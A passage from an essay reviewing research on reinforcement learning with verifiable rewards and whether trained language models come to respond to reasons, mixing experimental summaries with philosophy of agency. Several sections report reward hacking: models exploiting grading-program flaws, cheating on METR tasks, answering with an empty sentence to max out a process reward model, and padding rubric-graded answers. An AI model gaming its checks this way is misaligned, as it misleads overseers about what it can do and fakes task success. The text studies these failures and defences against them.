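Li and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on how many problems the verifier accepts the same wrong answer for. Suppose it wrongly accepts 17 for 3 × 4. When the model answers 17 to that problem, the update makes 17 more likely. But the model may also answer 17 to 6 × 8, where the verifier rejects it. Because the model uses the same weights for both problems, the update from that rejection can make 17 less likely on every problem. If the verifier accepted 17 on every problem, there would be no such update.

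They tested this on 64 multiplication problems, covering every pair of numbers from 2 to 9. Their network had about 100,000 parameters, few enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, while the number of false positives stayed the same.

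Before reinforcement learning, the share of accepted answers that were false positives averaged 0.128 across the problems. The table shows this share after training, with the standard error over ten runs.

| Which problems accept a given wrong answer | Share after training |
|---|---|
| One | 0.025 ± 0.005 |
| All 64 | 0.160 ± 0.050 |

The fall to 0.025 is clear, but the rise to 0.160 is uncertain because the ten runs behind it ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, below the starting value. At this setting, the experiment shows that training suppresses errors accepted on only one problem, but it does not establish that training amplifies errors accepted on all of them.

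Amplification did appear at other settings. When the researchers tripled the size of the updates, the wrong answer's share rose by an average of 0.60, and it rose in all ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer, while the share still fell for errors specific to one problem. With GRPO and groups of eight, it rose by 0.66 for fully shared errors. With still larger updates, even errors specific to one problem became more common. Shared errors reliably ended up with a larger share than unshared ones, except in a setting where training broke down, but the size of the updates affected whether either kind grew.

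To check that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The effect of sharing a wrong answer almost disappeared. They also repeated the experiment with base models that gave the wrong answer about equally often on every problem. The wrong answer's share then fell even when the verifier accepted it on half the problems. Rejections therefore work best against an error that the model also makes on problems where the verifier catches it.

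This could reconcile the earlier results, because the false positives in Zhang's study were specific to each programming problem, while the hack in *Countdown-Code* worked on every task. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and have not tested it on those models. Listing the trains' directions also fits, since it works on every task even though the names and directions change. But the shared error in the multiplication experiment was the same wrong answer each time, and a shared *method* of getting answers wrong might have a different effect.

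The kind of false positive matters when repairing a verifier. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of false positives, so an error count would have rated them equally. The model reached 98.7% accuracy when the repair removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, but 90.9% when it removed wrong answers specific to single problems. The gap grew to 38 points with larger updates.

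### Frontier systems

Evidence about the most capable systems comes mainly from tests of finished models. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which 13 frontier models performed tasks with software tools and exploited flaws in the grading program in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Better grading programs reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. The review found no studies that *trained* models on such tasks and measured the effect of verifier errors, so these rates can't be attributed to outcome rewards.

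Hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

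Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, completes 50 properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 62.5% if the evaluators exclude the attempts where it cheated. None of these figures is clearly its real success rate, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly.

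## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A teacher who suspects that her pupils are striking out digits can mark their working as well as their answers. Developers can similarly reward a model's reasoning as well as its answers. This should help if the failures described so far come from rewarding answers alone, but it won't help much if they come from reinforcement learning as such.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that the reward is the cause. When only the final answer counts, guessing an answer and then checking it is always better than giving up. The paper suggests penalising bad methods during training, but does not test this.

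Experiments that change the reward but keep the same training algorithm show that the reward makes a large difference, so reinforcement learning alone does not cause the problem. But models also learn to game rewards for reasoning. In one set of experiments, answers came to depend on the reasoning traces even though the reward was still only for answers.

### Marking each step

GRPO with an outcome reward can reinforce two errors that cancel out. A process reward scores each step separately, so it can discourage both.

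Researchers compared the two kinds of reward before RLVR became common. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that training only on the answers to word problems often produced "flaky" reasoning, while feedback on the steps substantially reduced errors. *Beyond Correctness* recounts that in 2023 Lightman and colleagues trained verifiers on a large collection of labelled steps, which worked better on the MATH problems than training on answers alone.

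Palandye and colleagues made a new comparison with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the GSM8K word problems. All their runs used GRPO with the same settings and differed only in the reward. The process reward was

correct steps / total steps

where a step counts as correct if its result matches a calculation in the published solution. Three runs mixed this with a reward for the final answer. The researchers measured accuracy on the full test set and examined the traces for 45 questions.

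| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy, but apparently not the best reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, this run produced more valid steps than the answer-only run, but in the paper's results only 10 of its 45 traces were valid, compared with 18 for the answer-only run. That gap could be chance, but the gap with the run that gave a 10% reward for the answer, which produced 27 valid traces, is harder to attribute to chance. Traces from the steps-only run were long and often contradicted themselves. This can happen because a step can match a line of the published solution without following from the previous step.

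The process reward also gives the model more information, because it depends on whether the intermediate numbers are correct as well as the final one. This could explain much of the gain in accuracy. The process reward also lowers the reward for a valid solution that takes a different route from the published one.

### Judging steps without a published solution

Many problems come with an answer but no worked solution. For these, developers can train a second model, a process reward model, to estimate whether each step of the language model's reasoning is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if the process reward model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

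In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first ran two such judges through tests similar to the stability and sensitivity tests. Rewording a solution hardly changed the judges' scores, which is the right result. But removing the question and leaving only the solution lowered the score from one judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by an average of just 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score therefore can't depend much on whether the solution answers the question.

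They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, using only a judge's score as the reward. With a 1.5B judge from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never rose above about 4%. With the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

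Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork judge was rewarding. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model, 0.641 for the trained model and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The rest may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. But a model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so rewarding correct answers might not have raised its accuracy either.

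How developers combine the step scores also matters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that adding the scores up is a main cause of hacking and that using the lowest score instead substantially reduces it. Ten mediocre steps at 0.6 add up to 6, more than the 3.6 from four good steps at 0.9, but using the lowest score favours the good steps. Yet the Qwen judge's reward was already the lowest score of any step, and the empty sentence did so well because a single harmless step has no weaker step to lower its reward.

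Models can also game step rewards by repeating themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned a process reward for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

Outside mathematics, even a careful judge has trouble identifying false sentences. Suppose a document says that the novel *1984* came out in 1949, and a model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949. The answer fits the document but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to decide first whether each sentence fits the documents and then whether it is true. Its F1 score for finding false sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.26 for a judge trained on whole answers. A score of 1 would mean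 that it caught every false sentence and flagged no true ones. They nevertheless report that training with the new judge improved the correctness of a model's answers by up to 30.3%. An inaccurate judge can still be useful for training, as can a verifier that makes random errors.

### Making answers depend on the trace

Yu and colleagues found that a model's answer often doesn't depend on its trace (low CIR) and that another model often can't get the answer from the trace (low SR). They tried two remedies. The first kept the same reward but added a stage before the usual reinforcement learning, in which the model imitated some worked traces from a stronger model, o3-mini. They used this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. The traces explained each step as if to a student, and the imitation stage did not train the model on the final answers.

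| Worked traces imitated | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples made a difference, and both measures improved during the reinforcement learning itself, which rewarded only answers. So rewarding only answers does not always weaken the link between trace and answer. On these tasks, the effect depended on whether the model already had a useful way of writing out its reasoning.

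The second remedy changed the reward and needed no worked traces. It paid

answer score + SR

or the same with CIR in place of SR. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. On tasks where the original model hardly ever succeeded, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, since it contains no information about how to solve the task.

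A model can raise either reward without reasoning better. It can raise its SR by copying the question into the trace, so that the other model no longer needs to see it separately. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting restatements of the question, and SR had still improved. CIR is higher when the answer stays uncertain until late in the trace, so a model can raise it by adding padding. In the earlier example, the answer became likely halfway through the trace and the CIR was 0.36. If padding delays that point to nine-tenths of the way through, the CIR rises to 0.64 with no change in the reasoning. Yu and colleagues report that the traces contained more of the intermediate steps specific to each task, so padding was probably not the main cause of the gain.

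Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct. With the weights that worked best, a wrong answer with a clear trace earns 1 from the combined SR reward, the same as a correct answer with a useless trace.

### Reasoning that another model can finish

*Beyond Correctness*, from February 2026, rewards a model for writing a reasoning trace that another model can use. Its method, reinforcement learning with transferable reward (RLTR), cuts the trace off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to a second model, called the receiver. The first model gets a reward of 1 if the receiver continues from there to the correct answer, and only 0.1 for answering correctly itself. It also gets a reward for formatting.

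The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 MATH problems, with a 3B Qwen model as the receiver. Each cell of the table gives average accuracy, then accuracy when the most common of 64 answers counts as the model's answer, both in per cent.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary RLVR | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 / 82.6 | 76.2 / 82.2 | 77.0 / 84.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 / 93.3 | 89.4 / 92.9 | 92.0 / 94.2 |
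| AMC23 | 46.2 / 60.8 | 52.8 / 61.7 | 53.5 / 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 / 16.7 | 11.6 / 18.9 | 14.8 / 21.1 |

(The abstract claims a gain of 3.6 points over RLVR on MATH-500 with 64 answers, but that is the gain with 16. With 64 it is 2.0.)

The paper argues that ordinary RLVR produces brittle reasoning, because it raised average accuracy on MATH-500 by five points without improving the majority vote. This is weak evidence, since the majority vote fell by at most one point on any test and rose on the two hardest. The result could also occur without brittle reasoning. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 60% to 95%, its average accuracy goes up, but the majority vote stays the same because the correct answer was already winning.

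A better sign of brittleness appeared late in the ordinary run, when the receiver became less successful at finishing the model's traces even though the model's own accuracy held steady.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLTR had a better majority vote than ordinary RLVR (63.4% against 59.8%) but lower average accuracy (45.0% against 50.0%). The choice of receiver also mattered. When a 3B Llama model finished the Qwen model's traces, accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, below ordinary RLVR. If the reward taught reasoning that any competent reader could follow, a receiver from another family should have worked about as well as one from the same family, though the Llama model may have been worse at mathematics.

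The easiest way to game this reward is to state the answer early in the trace, so that the receiver only has to copy it. RLTR's traces were more useful than the others even when the receiver was given only the first 10% to 30% of each trace. This could be because the early steps were informative or because the answer appeared early. Even if a trace helps the receiver, the first model may not have used it to reach its own answer.

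### Paying for honest confidence

Ordinary RLVR pays for guesses. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and his colleagues at MIT proposed a different reward, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The average reward then works out as

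p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is correct, p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should still choose the answer that is most likely to be correct. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being correct earns −0.80 on average if the model claims to be certain and 0.01 if it reports 10% confidence. Guessing is therefore still slightly rewarded when the model reports its confidence accurately.

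The squared penalty is important because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and would reward models for giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. Suppose a model has an even chance of being correct and honestly reports 50% confidence. With a natural-log penalty, it earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong, report zero confidence and earn 0. With the squared penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average.

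*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made models' confidence less accurate and that RLCR made it more accurate, including on tasks unlike those in training. Any loss of correct answers seems to be small. In later experiments by Puri and colleagues, including Damani, the RLCR model got 55% of first answers right on medical diagnosis, compared with 50% for ordinary RLVR. RLCR scored slightly lower than RLVR on questions with missing documents (17% compared with 19%) and on programming (27% compared with 29%).

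This scheme comes close to rewarding what Fogal and Worsnip call being reasonable, since the best confidence to report is the one the evidence supports. But a model can do quite well with crude evidence. If it gets 30% of geometry problems right, it can report 30% for all of them and be well calibrated on geometry, without noticing that one problem lacks a premise. It would get a higher reward for reporting lower confidence on that problem, but only if training includes such problems. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model expresses in its reasoning. *UCPO* starts from the observation that existing rewards for uncertainty can lead to reward hacking and overconfidence.

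### When the answer is an argument

If the task is to prove something, the answer is an argument, so checking it means checking the reasons. In a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every inference against fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model might write the numbers as 2a and 2b and derive 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Confident wording doesn't help a proof pass, and a proof with two errors that cancel out would fail. The success rate of unsound methods, *b* in the earlier notation, is close to zero.

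Someone still has to translate the problem into the formal language. The program checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question, so a model that writes its own formal statement could earn the reward by proving something easier. For proofs in ordinary language, the verifier has to be a person or another model, and a model may reward fluent mistakes, as the process reward models did.

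A valid proof can also use reasons that don't apply far beyond the cases it covers. Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number from 1 to 100. One proof calculates all hundred cases. Another uses the factorization n² + n = n(n + 1) and the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Both are valid and earn the same reward, but only the second still works if the problem changes to cover *all* whole numbers. Rewarding valid proofs removes bad arguments, but researchers would still have to change the problem to find out how the model responds when the reasons change.

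### Rubrics

Many questions in medicine and science have neither a single correct answer nor a proof. For these, developers can give a judge model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. If a rubric gives 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for naming the likely causes and 2 for asking about medication, a response that does the first two earns 8 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.8.

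In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on medical and scientific questions. In each subject, they compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models not used in training applied the same rubrics to the responses.

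The researchers measured how often all three panel members disagreed with the training judge on criteria it had newly begun to credit. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as accepting responses that met only half of a two-part criterion or crediting claims that the response never made.

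A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the models on the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

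Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the weighting of the rubrics explains the changes. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good response should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. All three members of the panel agreed on the direction of the changes, but they are language models and could share a bias.

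Other researchers are working on defences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so that they could tell when a model began to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training, and describes another method that hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step.

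### Learning the sign without the capacity

A model that responds to reasons will tend to write valid steps, rely on them, and be less confident when the evidence is weak. Each of the rewards above targets a sign of this kind. But rewarding a sign favours whatever produces it most reliably, which may not be responsiveness to reasons. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest, would also keep tidy accounts for that reason if his customers began to inspect them.

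Whether a model responds to reasons also depends on what it would do if the reasons were different, but most of these rewards score an output for only one version of the problem. CIR goes a little further by cutting the trace short, but this removes reasons without replacing them. A more demanding method would train the model on pairs of problems that differ in one premise and reward it only if it answered both correctly. Many shortcuts would then fail, just as the lists failed when the trains were renamed. But training could still include only some kinds of change, and a model could learn to handle those without learning to handle others.

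Rewarding a high CIR also makes it weaker evidence, just as an exam result is weaker evidence of what a pupil knows if the pupil has practised on the same paper. Researchers therefore need to keep some tests out of the reward, as they did with the panel in the rubric experiments.

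## Whether reasons learned for reward can be genuine

Even if a model passed every test described so far, a philosopher might deny that it responds to reasons. Some objections concern the training. If a capacity exists only because it was rewarded, perhaps it can't be a genuine sensitivity to reasons. Other objections are that the model may lack something reasoning requires, such as a grasp of how its premises support its conclusion. Experiments can help with more of these objections than one might expect, but not with all of them.

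### Reasons as a mere means to reward

RLVR rewards accepted answers, so a valid derivation earns nothing unless it leads to one. It may not follow that a model trained this way can value good reasons only as a means to reward, as Kant's shopkeeper values fair prices only as a means to profit.

The reason a capacity exists need not play any part when someone uses it. Parental love probably evolved because it helped children survive, yet a father who comforts a crying child isn't thinking about how many descendants he will have. A pupil who learned to divide to get good marks may still divide correctly long after anyone stops marking her work. Inferring what a model values from what its training rewarded is a version of the redescription fallacy, and Millière and Buckner cite a discussion of that fallacy that uses the same analogy with natural selection.

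The shopkeeper thinks about profit when he sets his prices, so he would raise them if he learned that his customers no longer noticed them. A trained model usually gets no reward for its answers, but it still writes derivations. Further training with a different verifier might change its habits, but the pupil's habits might also have been different if he had gone to a different school.

Moral philosophers have a similar worry about explanations. Suppose a man saves his wife from drowning and believes a moral theory that justifies saving spouses by its good effects on society. She may wish he had simply done it for her. In *Reasoning First*, Hieronymi (2019) calls this problem "bleed through". If someone believes an explanation of why a fact is a reason, the explanation tends to become part of their reason for acting. Mark Schroeder thinks such explanations can stay in the background, but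 Hieronymi disagrees.

Even on her view, an explanation can affect a person's reasons only if the person believes it. The history of rewards could therefore undermine a model's reasons only if the model represented that history, or the reward, and the representation influenced its answers. A model trained on arithmetic has no obvious need for such a representation. The concern is more plausible for a model whose reasoning traces refer to what a grader will accept.

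The history of a capacity is still relevant, however. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) builds on the view that a history of learning or selection can set the standard by which something succeeds or fails. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, so a heart that pumps badly is failing. The thumping sound did not help them survive, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be failing.

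On this view, reward helps to determine what a model's internal states are *for*, which may support the claim that its reasons can be genuine. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that even if predicting text does not give these states the function of representing the world, later training on human preferences can, because it selects them for contributing to factually accurate outputs. Rewarding correct answers seems at least as well suited to giving them that function.

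The same view also creates a problem, because a history of selection can fit more than one account of what was selected. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Philosophers have long argued over whether the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies or small dark things, since detecting either would have fed its ancestors equally well. Likewise, if every answer that a verifier accepted during training was correct, the training history fits "finds correct answers" and "finds accepted answers" equally well. If the verifier also accepted some wrong answers, the history fits "finds accepted answers" better. Experiments are still needed to show what the model does on new problems where correct and accepted answers differ.

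### A goal the learner cannot revise

A stronger version of the objection concerns the fixed reward rather than the history. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, imagines an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes. The agent can choose grapes only by mistake or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. Learning can't change this ranking, because the reward function is the standard that guides the learning. Adding a higher-order reward function that selects among lower ones doesn't solve the problem, because the higher-order function is fixed in the same way. Sripada concludes that such agents are not morally responsible for what they do, and adds that humans may be agents of this kind.

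Sripada considers an objection from Bayesian learning, in which people start with degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. With enough evidence, people who started far apart usually end up agreeing, so perhaps agents' aims could converge in the same way. Sripada replies that the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, such as the squared-error score, rather than to the starting beliefs, and that this standard stays fixed too.

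This seems right, but it shows why his argument does not carry over to reasons for belief. Nobody denies that a Bayesian's beliefs respond to evidence just because the standard of accuracy never changes. The fixed standard makes following the evidence worthwhile, and the calibration reward described earlier uses a squared-error score for this purpose. A fixed reward for correct answers is therefore no obstacle to responding to reasons for thinking that an answer is correct, unless the verifier's standard is wrong. In that case it is an obstacle, because training with that verifier will not teach the model about the error.

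Sripada's agent also knows how much reward its actions will bring. GRPO never trains a language model to predict reward, so the trained model may have no internal ranking of outcomes that matches the verifier's.

Another way to avoid the problem is to supply the reasons separately. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes adding a module to a reinforcement learner that contains moral reasons and their order of priority. The module filters out any action that the best reasons don't support, and a human or artificial judge improves it by giving feedback on particular cases. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed, and the module ranks helping an injured person above arriving on time. The robot then can't choose to drive past an injured person, however much reward that would bring.

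The whole system now responds to the injured person, but the part that learned from reward might not, since it may just choose the fastest option left. This design also needs someone to specify the kinds of reasons and how they rank. That may be feasible for a few moral obligations, but it would be much harder for every consideration that can be relevant to a mathematics problem.

### Reward as a reason and reward as a cause

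A model that games its verifier might seem to respond to reasons extremely well. In the train puzzles, the weaker verifier accepted a list of directions in place of a rule, and a list is easier to produce. Someone whose only aim was to pass the check would have a strong reason to write a list. On this argument, the model does respond to reasons, though different ones from those the developers had in mind.

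However, reasons are reasons for particular things. Hieronymi argues that a reason is fundamentally a consideration that bears on a question. The colours of the cars bear on the question of which rule governs the trains, whereas the gap in the verifier bears on the question of what to write in order to pass.

This fits McHugh's point about incentives. A bribe to believe that it will rain tomorrow makes the belief useful but isn't evidence of rain. Philosophers call the bribe the wrong kind of reason for the belief, rather than a weak one, because even doubling it would provide no evidence.

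The argument about gaming is therefore partly right. Writing a list is an action, and the gap in the verifier can be a good reason for it if the aim is to pass. But an answer to the puzzle is also supposed to state a rule, and the gap is no reason to believe that the list is one. A model that games the verifier may be good at practical reasoning and still ignore the reasons that bear on the question it was asked.

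A shortcut can still involve the right kind of reason. The Stanford professor's guesses were usually correct, so a model that copied them was relying on the right kind of reason, although copying was a poor substitute for doing the calculation.

All this assumes that passing the check is a reason *for the model*, but it might only be a cause of the model's habits. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which it acts. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, that explains his absence, but it isn't a consideration he acted on. He also distinguishes structuring causes, such as how a robot was programmed, from triggering causes in its environment. In RLVR, past rewards would be structuring causes and the prompt would be a triggering cause, and neither has to be a reason for which the model acts.

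Even a representation of the reward inside the model would not be enough. Hieronymi recounts Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be safe and realises that he would be safer if he let go of the rope holding his partner. The thought unnerves him so much that he drops the rope by accident. His desire and belief cause him to drop it, and would give him a reason to, but he doesn't drop it *for* that reason. Similarly, information about the verifier might make the model more likely to produce a list through association alone, without any reasoning about what to submit.

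An experiment could help separate reason from cause. Researchers could tell a model trained with the weaker verifier that a new verifier will rename the trains before checking its answer. The model should stop writing lists if it writes them because they pass, but it may carry on if training has merely given it the habit. In a second prompt, researchers could say that the verifier renames the trains only *after* deciding the reward. This would control for the possibility that any mention of renaming reminds the model what the task requires.

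The existing results don't settle the matter. Helff and colleagues describe GPT-5 as using lists mainly when it can't find a rule, which suggests that it assesses the alternatives to some extent. But it could also have a habit of writing a list when no rule fits. In the arithmetic experiments where the verifier accepted any output containing a certain word, habit is the simpler explanation.

### Looking ahead

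Patrick Butlin has made the most direct case that reinforcement learning can produce agents, and that some of them act for reasons. He starts by contrasting two older systems, the image classifier AlexNet and DQN, which plays Atari games. During training, AlexNet's feedback specifies the correct label for each image, and its own answer doesn't affect which image comes next. DQN's only feedback is the change in its score, and each move affects what appears on the screen next.

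DQN therefore has to learn which moves are worth making for the sake of later ones. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and after each move it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount for delay. Suppose a move earns nothing but leads to a position worth 10 points, and γ is 0.9. If the move's estimated value is 0, the adjustment is in proportion to 0 + 9 − 0 = 9. The move comes to look valuable because of what it makes possible. Butlin calls behaviour that a system produces for this sort of reason instrumental, and argues that it marks the difference between agents and systems like AlexNet.

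RLVR seems to meet this condition. The reward does not specify which tokens the model should write, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Training makes an early step more likely because it tends to lead to an accepted answer. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university teaching slides, attributes to Butlin the reservation that training chatbots on human preferences makes them sensitive to each token's value for the current response but does not extend over a whole conversation. Single-answer RLVR has a similar limit, since the episode ends with the answer.

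Butlin (2024) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that it may be reasonable to credit a system with acting for reasons if it searches ahead using a model of its environment. Suppose a robot usually turns left to take the lift, then learns that the lift is broken. If it has learned only that turning left is valuable, it will keep turning left until repeated failure teaches it otherwise. If it can work out where each turn leads, the broken lift can count against turning left before the robot has had a bad experience there, and it will take the stairs instead.

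GRPO does not build in any such search, but training might still produce it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model trained on chess learned to look several moves ahead, and that language models have learned similar mechanisms for planning moves in text-based games. They also describe Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of Othello games. Changing its internal representation of the board changes its next move accordingly, but there is no evidence that it uses the representation to try out sequences of future moves. None of this evidence isolates the effect of RLVR.

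A reasoning model can also search in writing. Suppose it has to make 19 out of 3, 5 and 8. In its trace, it might try 5 × 8 − 3, get 37, and then try 3 × 8 − 5, which gives 19. If the model abandons the first attempt because it gives 37, it has worked out the result of a possible answer and rejected it for failing to meet the goal. That looks very much like what Butlin describes. But if the model had already settled on its answer, the written search played no part in choosing it.

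Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the target in the prompt to 37 just before the model judges its first attempt. A model that is really searching should stop at that attempt. Results from cutting traces short suggest the outcome would vary by task, since answers depended heavily on the trace for difficult MATH problems but hardly at all for many simpler tasks.

Even if RLVR models meet Butlin's condition, it doesn't separate good reasoning from bad. A model that tries strings and works out the result of each looks ahead. When a string produces the required output, the model has an excellent reason to submit it, but it may have had no reason to try that string before any other. A model that predicts which wrong answers a verifier will accept also looks ahead. A model can also draw a simple conclusion from two premises without searching.

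Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, raises the opposite worry, that the condition is too easy to meet. He thinks it amounts only to goal-directed control, in which a system calculates which action has the best expected outcome. The human brain may do this when it adjusts the muscles of an arm, but the person can't reflect on those calculations or consciously experience them. Dung suggests that to act for reasons, a system may need to represent its reasons *as* reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. He treats having beliefs and this ability as sufficient for intentional action, but leaves open whether something less demanding would also be enough.

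### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Millière and Buckner summarise a related requirement, Paul Boghossian's taking condition, under which a step from premises to a conclusion is an inference only if the reasoner takes the premises to justify the conclusion. If the thought of rain makes someone think of wet pavements only because the two often occur together in songs, the first thought has caused the second, but the person hasn't inferred anything.

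An outcome reward doesn't guarantee that a model takes its premises to support anything, because a bare habit that leads from the same premises to the same answers earns the same reward. But if assessing whether each step follows sometimes lets a model catch a mistake and get an answer it would otherwise have missed, the reward would favour that capacity for the same reason that it can favour valid derivations.

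It is also unclear what taking the premises to support the conclusion involves. If it is a further belief, the reasoner needs to infer the conclusion from the premises and that belief. This inference would need another taking, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described a regress of this kind in 1895. A defender can reply that taking is part of following a rule and not an additional premise, but then it is harder to say what a model that reliably follows the rule is missing.

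Requiring reflection on every inference would also exclude much ordinary reasoning, since even adults seldom stop to consider whether their premises support their conclusions. Reasoning models write sentences such as "wait, that doesn't follow", which look like reflection but could be a habit of style. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether the model drops the conclusion when it writes such a sentence and keeps it when the sentence is removed.

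For these reasons, many philosophers and cognitive scientists prefer less demanding accounts. Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes that depend on the particular content from those that apply the same procedure to any content. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the particular content. Concluding "the wug sleeps" from "if the blick is red, the wug sleeps" and "the blick is red" could be a case of applying a general procedure, since "wug" and "blick" are invented words and there is no prior knowledge of them to draw on.

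A procedure that ignores content can still be invalid, like the pupil's trick of striking out shared digits, which applies in the same way to any digits. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, which Millière and Buckner also describe, excludes such tricks because it requires the representations to be structured like sentences and the rule to be a logical one that aims to preserve truth. Buckner's own account is less demanding and sets a minimum that animals without language could meet. It allows reasoning by similarity and by rules of thumb that suit the environment. A language model would meet this minimum if general procedures that are sensitive to structure, and not just memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, guided its internal processing.

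Some networks appear to meet Shea's standard on simple tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to find the value of a variable in short programs, where one line might set b equal to a and another might set c equal to b. They intervened on the network's internal states and found that it had learned to follow these chains whatever the variables and values were. Earlier in training, it had relied on shallow heuristics. The result shows that statistical training can replace a heuristic with a general procedure, though the network was not a large language model and the experiment did not involve RLVR.

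Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models trained on ordinary text can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But when the valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, other parts of the network can override that mechanism. People make similar mistakes, and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

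Measuring this override before and after RLVR would be useful. If the training weakened it on new topics, the reward would have made the model's conclusions depend more on its premises and less on how believable the conclusions are. If accuracy rose while the override stayed the same, the improvement would probably have had another cause.

### Denials that experiments can and cannot reach

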